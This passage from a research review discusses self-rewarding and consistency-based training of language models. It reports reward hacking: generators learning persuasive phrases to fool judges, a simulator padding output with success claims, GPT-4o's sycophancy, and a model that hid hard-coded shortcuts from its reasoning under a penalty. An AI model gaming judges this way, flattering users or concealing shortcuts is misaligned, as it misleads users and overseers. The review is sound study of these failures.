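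They also trained the model on eight tasks together and tested it on five others. Average accuracy on those five rose from 39.3 to 40.9 per cent, and the trained model tended to become more accurate as a judge. The frozen copy supplied all the rewards, so the improvement in judging did not affect training.

### When the judge becomes too easy to persuade

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a model judge its own answers for much longer. Qwen3-4B-Base solved school mathematics problems, then read each solution followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability the model gave to "Yes". The judge used the generator's current parameters, so it changed with every update.

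Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, almost as fast as in training with true answers. Some of this gain may have come from learning to put the answer where the scoring program checked for it, as with the majority-vote results on the same problems. When training continued well past this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer and included assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The 2021 forum proposal had predicted this persuasive style.

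Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the self-judge's scores with those of three frozen models from other families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed, because the generator found phrases that most of the judges accepted. When the only judge was a frozen SmolLM3 or Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

Giving the judge a few correct answers worked much better. When it received the correct answer before giving its verdict on 10 per cent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1 per cent, accuracy fell only slightly.

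The reward is the log of the judge's "Yes" probability, which may explain why so few problems with known answers were enough. Suppose the judge doesn't have the answer and gives an honest correct solution a "Yes" probability of 0.90 and a persuasive wrong one 0.99. The wrong solution then gains log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095. When the judge has the answer, the probabilities might be 0.99 for the correct solution and 0.0001 for the wrong one, a loss of 9.2. Even if the judge has the answer to only one problem in a hundred, this loss almost cancels the gain from the rest. The generator also can't distinguish the problems that come with an answer, so it can't limit its persuasive phrases to the others.

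The question the judge is asked also matters. In another experiment, the generator's prompt included the correct answer during training but a random answer during testing. Models rewarded for correctness, whether it was checked against the true answers or by the self-judge, learned to justify whatever answer they were given. When the judge was instead asked whether the solution led logically to an answer, even a wrong one, the trained model solved over 80 per cent of the test problems, more than the models rewarded for correctness.

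Rentschler and Roberts asked the model whether its answer was consistent with a supplied passage, and added this judgement to a reward for matching the true answer. The results were mixed. Accuracy rose from 61.8 to 70.4 per cent on passages that contradict common knowledge, where the model should follow the passage. On eight ordinary reading datasets, average accuracy fell from 62.1 to 57.0 per cent. The largest fall was on DROP, from 50.7 to 24.2 per cent, which is below the untrained model's 33.3. DROP questions often require a calculation, and the judge may have treated calculated answers as unsupported because they don't appear in the passage.

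### Self-reward fidelity

To separate a bad judge from a judge that is getting worse, researchers have to measure its accuracy on the answers the model currently writes. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, call this self-reward fidelity:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big].$$

The average is over prompts $x$ and the model's own answers $y$. The oracle's score is $o$ and the self-judge's is $r_\theta$, both between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no verdicts, $F$ is the share of answers on which the two agree. GPT-5 served as the oracle.

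Fidelity can mislead unless it is read alongside a measure of answer quality. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned to reply safely to questions, some of which were harmful. At the start, 89.9 per cent of its replies were safe and its fidelity was 84.8 per cent. A judge that called every reply safe would have had a higher fidelity, 89.9 per cent, but would have been useless for training because it would never prefer one reply to another.

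Zhu and colleagues trained the model using the method of Yuan and colleagues. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five replies per prompt, judged them and was trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. Without added errors, answer quality rose from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent and fidelity from 84.8 to 91.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues then reversed some of the judge's correct verdicts in the first round. Reversing 80 per cent of the correct verdicts cut the initial fidelity to 17.0 per cent, and answer quality fell to 11.6 per cent.

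That collapse is unsurprising, since most verdicts in the first round were wrong. The runs with only a few errors are more informative. Reversing 5 per cent of the correct verdicts almost eliminated the improvement, and reversing 15 per cent led to a loss of 13.3 points.

### The frozen-judge control

Wrong labels would do some harm under any judge, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs with a frozen copy of the starting model as judge. Both versions had the same first update, with the same replies and errors. From the second round on, they added no errors, and the only planned difference was whether the judge changed with the generator. The answer-quality figures below are calculated from the changes they report and rounded to whole numbers.

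| Initial fidelity | After the shared update | After round 3, self-judge | After round 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| 76.3% | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| 72.1% | 89% | 77% | 89% |
| 17.0% | 60% | 12% | 54% |

At an initial fidelity of 72.1 per cent, the first-round update, which both versions shared, did almost no damage. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by a further 12.8 points with the self-judge and by 0.1 with the frozen judge. Nearly all the harm therefore came from the judge's deterioration, which is unusually direct evidence of evaluator drift because the two versions differ in little else. At an initial fidelity of 17.0 per cent, freezing the judge reduced the later loss from 48.8 points to 6.0 but could not undo the damage from the first round.

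Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model, failed even without added errors. Over three ordinary rounds, its share of safe replies fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent and its fidelity fell from 71.8 to 44.4 per cent. A judge that approved every reply would have a fidelity equal to the share of safe replies, so this judge may have come to approve almost everything. Two six-round runs of Llama-3.1-8B on manipulated prompts ended with similarly close pairs, 41.4 and 42.2 per cent in one and 25.6 and 27.8 per cent in the other. The run with 80 per cent of verdicts reversed doesn't fit this explanation, since its final fidelity was 43.8 per cent, far above its answer quality.

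The choice of prompts can start the same decline. In one test, Zhu and colleagues concentrated training on questions where the self-judge most often disagreed with GPT-5, and Llama-3.1-8B finished at 74.5 per cent instead of 92.2. In another, they put general advice before each question, chosen to raise the self-judge's score without improving the answer, and the model finished at 71.3 per cent. With a frozen judge, quality stabilised after the first round in both tests. Both attacks were deliberate, but a developer who selected unusually difficult prompts might reproduce the first by accident.

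Checking fidelity during training takes fairly few oracle labels. With 32 answers labelled by the oracle, the estimates averaged 90.5 per cent for the healthy run and 73.3 per cent for the run on the selected questions, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points.

### Why one update changes both roles

Let $g_A$ be the gradient of a loss for answering and $g_J$ the gradient of a loss for judging. Both depend on the same parameters. A small training step $-\eta g_A$ changes the judging loss by approximately

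$$-\eta\,\langle g_J, g_A\rangle.$$

If the inner product is positive, a step that improves the answers also improves the judge. This could explain why Yuan and colleagues' model got better at both answering and judging. Wrong verdicts change $g_A$, and if they make the inner product negative, the same step makes the judge worse.

For example, a model with two parameters might have $g_J = (1, 1)$ and, with good verdicts, $g_A = (2, -1)$. The inner product is 1, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the judging loss by about 0.1. If errors in the verdicts change $g_A$ to $(1, -2)$, the inner product is −1 and the same step raises the judging loss by about 0.1, so a worse judge labels the next batch.

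Measurements on real models fit this account. Gradients from the oracle's labels were generally aligned with the judging gradient, while those from training on the selected questions were often opposed to it. The proof covers only a single small step, and Zhu and colleagues did not prove that the errors must grow from round to round.

### Shielding the judge from updates

Their remedy removes part of each update that would change the judge. It uses 16 fixed question-answer pairs, called probes. For each probe, the verdict score is the log-probability of "safe" minus that of "unsafe", and its gradient shows which parameter changes would alter the verdict. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these 16 gradients, a proposed update $\Delta$ becomes

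$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\,QQ^{\top}\Delta.$$

The term $QQ^{\top}\Delta$ is the part of the update that would change the verdicts on the probes, and $\alpha = 0.5$ removes half of it. If the only probe gradient in the two-parameter example points along $(1, 1)$, the harmful gradient $(1, -2)$ has the component $(-0.5, -0.5)$ in that direction. Removing half of this component leaves $(1.25, -1.75)$, whose inner product with $g_J$ is −0.5, so the harm to the judge is halved.

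| Answer quality after three rounds | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, selected prompts | Qwen-2.5-7B, selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.9% | 89.9% | 86.6% |
| Projection | 91.9% | 85.2% | 81.7% |
| Frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% | 79.4% |

On the selected prompts, the frozen judge did better than projection with Llama but worse with Qwen. Qwen's quality fell to 79.1 per cent in the first round with the frozen judge and hardly recovered. Freezing can't help in the first round, because the frozen copy and the self-judge are still the same model and give the same verdicts, whereas projection changes the update from the start. Neither method prevented a net loss on these prompts, and the small differences come from single runs.

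Projection added 2.4 per cent to the running time of each round. Peak GPU memory rose from 66.1 to 70.3 gigabytes, and main memory from 2.1 to 15.1. Projection also hinders learning, because it can't distinguish changes that harm the judge from changes that improve it. On ordinary prompts, about 45 per cent of what it removed, measured by squared size, would have improved the judge and 40 per cent would have harmed it. On the selected prompts, the shares were 15 and 76 per cent. Removing the whole component instead of half lowered final quality on ordinary prompts from 91.9 to 90.5 per cent. The probes also have to resemble the task. Safety probes raised quality by 10.7 points on the safety task, but by only 2.8 on general-knowledge questions.

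Rentschler and Roberts, by contrast, found little difference between a live judge and a frozen one. They used ordinary mathematics problems without added errors, so the judge was probably reliable enough at the start that updating it did little harm. The two experiments also concern different failures. Freezing a judge prevents evaluator drift, but a generator can still learn to persuade a frozen judge, as the runs with SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 suggest. Zhu and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO, which may have been too few for the generator to learn this.

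### Settling the labels before reinforcement learning

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a model's own judgements only before reinforcement learning. The method searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another, then trains a preference model on them. That preference model supplies the reward during reinforcement learning, so it acts as an ordinary fixed discriminator for the generator.

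In the version for large datasets, the pretrained model labels every example. A program then repairs logical conflicts, such as one label ranking reply A above B and another ranking B above A. Next it divides the examples into several parts, keeping logically linked ones together. For each part, a copy of the model trains on the labels in all the other parts and then relabels that part, so a label tends to survive if it can be predicted from the others. The program repairs any new conflicts, merges the parts and trains the model on the result, and the process repeats.

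*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) interprets this as a search for the set of behaviours that is jointly most probable under the pretrained model. It reports that this method and several related ones have matched fine-tuning on true labels. It also describes the full pipeline as semi-supervised, because the search for coherence is only one part of the training.

Labels can predict one another well and still be wrong. Suppose the model labels the longer reply as better in every pair. These labels don't contradict one another, and a copy of the model trained on most of them would predict the rest almost perfectly. A preference model trained on them would reward length, and reinforcement learning would then produce longer and longer replies.

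## Reports from large training runs

Most of the experiments so far compared two runs that differed in one respect. Developers of released models seldom publish such comparisons. They change several things at once, train a model, and explain afterwards what they think happened. Their accounts are observational evidence. They can show that a failure occurs in practice, but establishing its cause usually takes a control run that differs only in the suspected cause. A finished model is also just one point on an over-optimisation curve, so its score can't show whether quality had already peaked. And because companies choose what to publish, their accounts are weak evidence of how common each failure is.

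Most of the published failures involve learned rewards in general, not contradiction detectors.

### Disclosed consistency rewards

Some developers disclose a reward for consistency, usually between a model's reasoning and its answer. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes one used to train an image and video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. In a late stage of reinforcement learning, another model scores responses that simple rules can't easily check. The score depends on how well the response matches a reference answer, whether its reasoning is consistent, and whether it relates to the key attributes. Because the same model applies all three criteria, readers can't tell from the finished model's performance what the consistency criterion contributed.

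*R1-Reward* (2025) explains why such a reward needs care. Its model compares two answers and picks the one that people would prefer. During training, the model sometimes reasoned badly and still picked the right answer, and the reward for right answers reinforced this. A separate reward for agreement between reasoning and verdict could have given a wrong verdict a high total, so the developers multiplied, as *MOCC-R1* does:

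$$r = r_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,r_{\text{format}}.$$

If each component is 0 or 1, a well-formatted correct verdict earns 2.0 with supporting reasoning and 1.5 without it. A well-formatted wrong verdict earns 0.5 whether or not the reasoning supports it. Under a plain sum with the same weights, a wrong verdict with supporting reasoning would earn 1.0.

*Thyme* (2025) describes a model that reasons about images partly by writing code. Its training also gives the consistency bonus only to correct answers. A judge model with 72 billion parameters scores how well the last 500 characters of the reasoning agree with the answer. Adding this bonus improved performance, but having the same judge score the quality of the whole reasoning made performance worse. Comparing two short texts is probably easier for a judge than grading a long argument.

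Both designs avoid directly rewarding consistent wrong answers, which became much more common in *CLARITY*. But both require a set of known correct answers, so they lose the main advantage of a contradiction reward, which is that it can be used without one.

### A proof checker that labels its own training data

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a released model trained against a verifier that looks for flaws in mathematical proofs, including but not limited to contradictions. The verifier checks each proof without a reference solution and lists the flaws it finds. It then scores the proof 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal error.

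Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier to match scores from mathematical experts. However, it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. They therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the flaws listed by the verifier exist, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Because the meta-verifier's scores were also part of the reward, some of this gain may reflect the meta-verifier's biases.

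The proof generator also contradicted the verifier about its own work. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The remedy was a combined reward:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}.$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if the generator's score matches the verifier's and the generator's analysis is accurate. The rewards for accurate analyses in the required format are as follows.

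| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Here, a success reported as a success receives about four times the reward of a failure reported as a failure. A reward for agreement alone would be the same in both cases.

As the generator improved, the verifier needed labels for new and harder proofs. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts who labeled proofs. The verifier examines each proof many times, and repeated meta-verification checks the flaws it reports. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score hold up, the proof receives that score. If no reported flaw holds up, the proof counts as rigorous. The procedure discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

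This approach to the label problem replaces outside information with computation, which works only for some errors. If the verifier detects a flaw in one reading out of five, sixteen independent readings have a 97 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. But more readings don't help if the verifier never detects the flaw, and retraining then reinforces the error, as with any detector that labels its own training data. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, so such cases may have been rare.

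Experts also graded the model's best competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results are good evidence that the generator learned to write sound proofs, not merely proofs the verifier would accept. They don't show how much retraining the verifier helped, because Shao and colleagues compare the finished model with other companies' models and not with a version trained against a frozen verifier.

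### A simulated computer that praised itself

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, June 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of rewards that failed. Its models simulate the computer systems that AI agents use. For example, when an agent types a command, the model predicts what the terminal would display. Predictions should be consistent with earlier turns, so if the agent deleted a file three commands ago, a list of the folder's contents should no longer include it.

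The reward comes mainly from a language model that rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The consistency rating measures whether the output is coherent in itself and with earlier turns, so it serves as a contradiction check. The total is the sum of the five ratings. If a contradiction lowers the consistency rating from 5 to 1 and leaves the others at 5, the total falls from 25 to 21.

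The Qwen Team also tried a simpler reward, in which a judge decided whether a prediction could plausibly have come from a real system. Training barely converged, mainly because the judge rejected good predictions (false negatives). When a prediction is identical or nearly identical to the real output, the judge has no sound basis for telling them apart, so its verdict adds noise to the reward. Rewards were more useful when the judge compared each prediction with the starting model's attempt and decided which was closer to the real output, but training was still slow.

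The final judge's instructions reduce false negatives by dividing output into three types. Content that the commands determine, such as the result of a calculation, must match exactly. Details of the existing system, such as the version of an installed program, need only be plausible. For details that change on every run, such as process numbers, the judge checks only the format and range. A contradiction detector could use similar rules to avoid penalising differences that don't matter.

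In another failure, training quickly collapsed when several examples came from the same session and so shared a long opening. Using only one turn from each session solved the problem. Developers who train on persona conversations might need the same precaution, since the lines of one conversation also share a history.

The generator also learned to exploit the judge. It inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into the simulated output, or repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised the scores without making the simulation more accurate. Rentschler and Roberts saw a similar persuasive style in small experiments with self-judges.

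As part of the remedy, the Qwen Team used a program to test whether predictions were correct on a subset of the examples. The program returns 0 or 25, and no phrase can influence the result. The team mixed the judge's ratings and these tests in a ratio of nine to one, and describes the tests as an objective anchor. It also removed the generator's reasoning before the judge read the output, and required exact matches wherever the commands determine the content. Training was stable with these measures in place, but the account of the failed rewards gives no scores or learning curves, and it doesn't separate the effect of the tests from that of the other measures.

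A simulation can be consistent without being factual. For example, a simulated computer can keep track of which files the agent deleted but show made-up contents for the rest. Factuality improved most during training, by 11.3 per cent, but remained the lowest of the five ratings throughout. On the team's benchmark, three judging models all ranked format and consistency highest and factuality lowest.

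Results on Claw-Eval, a separate benchmark of agent tasks, give some evidence that the simulations are useful. An agent trained on tasks simulated by the larger model improved from 65.4 to 69.7, compared with 66.7 when a general Qwen model ran the simulation. However, the simulator had gone through two other stages of training before reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, or of the consistency rating within it.

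### User feedback and flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Four days later, the company began restoring the previous version. It suspects that a change in the mix of rewards caused the behaviour, and no contradiction detector was involved.

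According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

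This can happen even if the primary reward stays the same. In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering reply has the higher weighted average once user feedback has more than about 43 per cent of the weight. Adding a consistency reward to an existing mix could dilute the other rewards in the same way, even if its detector made no mistakes.

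OpenAI had tested the update, but none of its deployment evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial was a weak check on the new reward because such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. Users who reward flattery during training will probably reward it in a trial too.

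A detector that reads one conversation at a time would probably also have missed the fault, because the conflict appears only between replies to different users, as in the MSG example.

The explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the harm may have come from the combination. Fully separating the effects of the feedback reward, the memory change and the fresher data would take eight runs, one for each combination of including or omitting them.

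### A habit that outlived its reward

*Where the goblins came from* (2026), also from OpenAI, is another case about learned rewards in general. It traces why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors, a harmless habit. Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins in them.

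The company compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined. This is better evidence than a guess based on the finished model, because it links the habit to a particular reward.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it had been rewarded. Mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Some model outputs then became examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5, whose training began before OpenAI found the cause, never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

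This feedback loop runs through the training data as well as the reward. A frozen judge prevented most of the later decline in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, but it would not stop feedback through the data. If a consistency reward taught a model to say that opening hours can vary, and developers reused its replies as training examples, the next model could learn the same evasion without being trained against the detector. To stop the references to goblins, the company removed the reward that favoured them and filtered the training data.

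### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Although Google is a large developer, the run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

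During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

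Unlike the GPT-4o case, this one has a comparison run. When the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty in a similar run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the decline. Other developers have made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that it affected about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning).

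A penalty for contradictions could have a similar effect, though this is an inference, because Google's run had no contradiction detector. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it can't find the bug and will hard-code the expected output, then writes in its reply to the user that it fixed the bug. A detector that reads both texts would find a contradiction. The model could avoid the penalty by fixing the bug, by disclosing the hard-coding in its reply, or by leaving the plan to hard-code out of its reasoning, which may be the easiest of the three to learn.

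The parallel is closest for rewards that compare reasoning with answers, since they deliberately expose the reasoning to training. It is weaker for a detector that reads only a chatbot's replies, which puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. Another difference is that Google penalised shortcuts, whereas a consistency reward can favour a candid answer that matches candid reasoning.

Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it looked for signs of them in the solutions as well as in the reasoning. The equivalent for a contradiction reward would be to count false statements directly, including those that don't contradict anything else the model has written.
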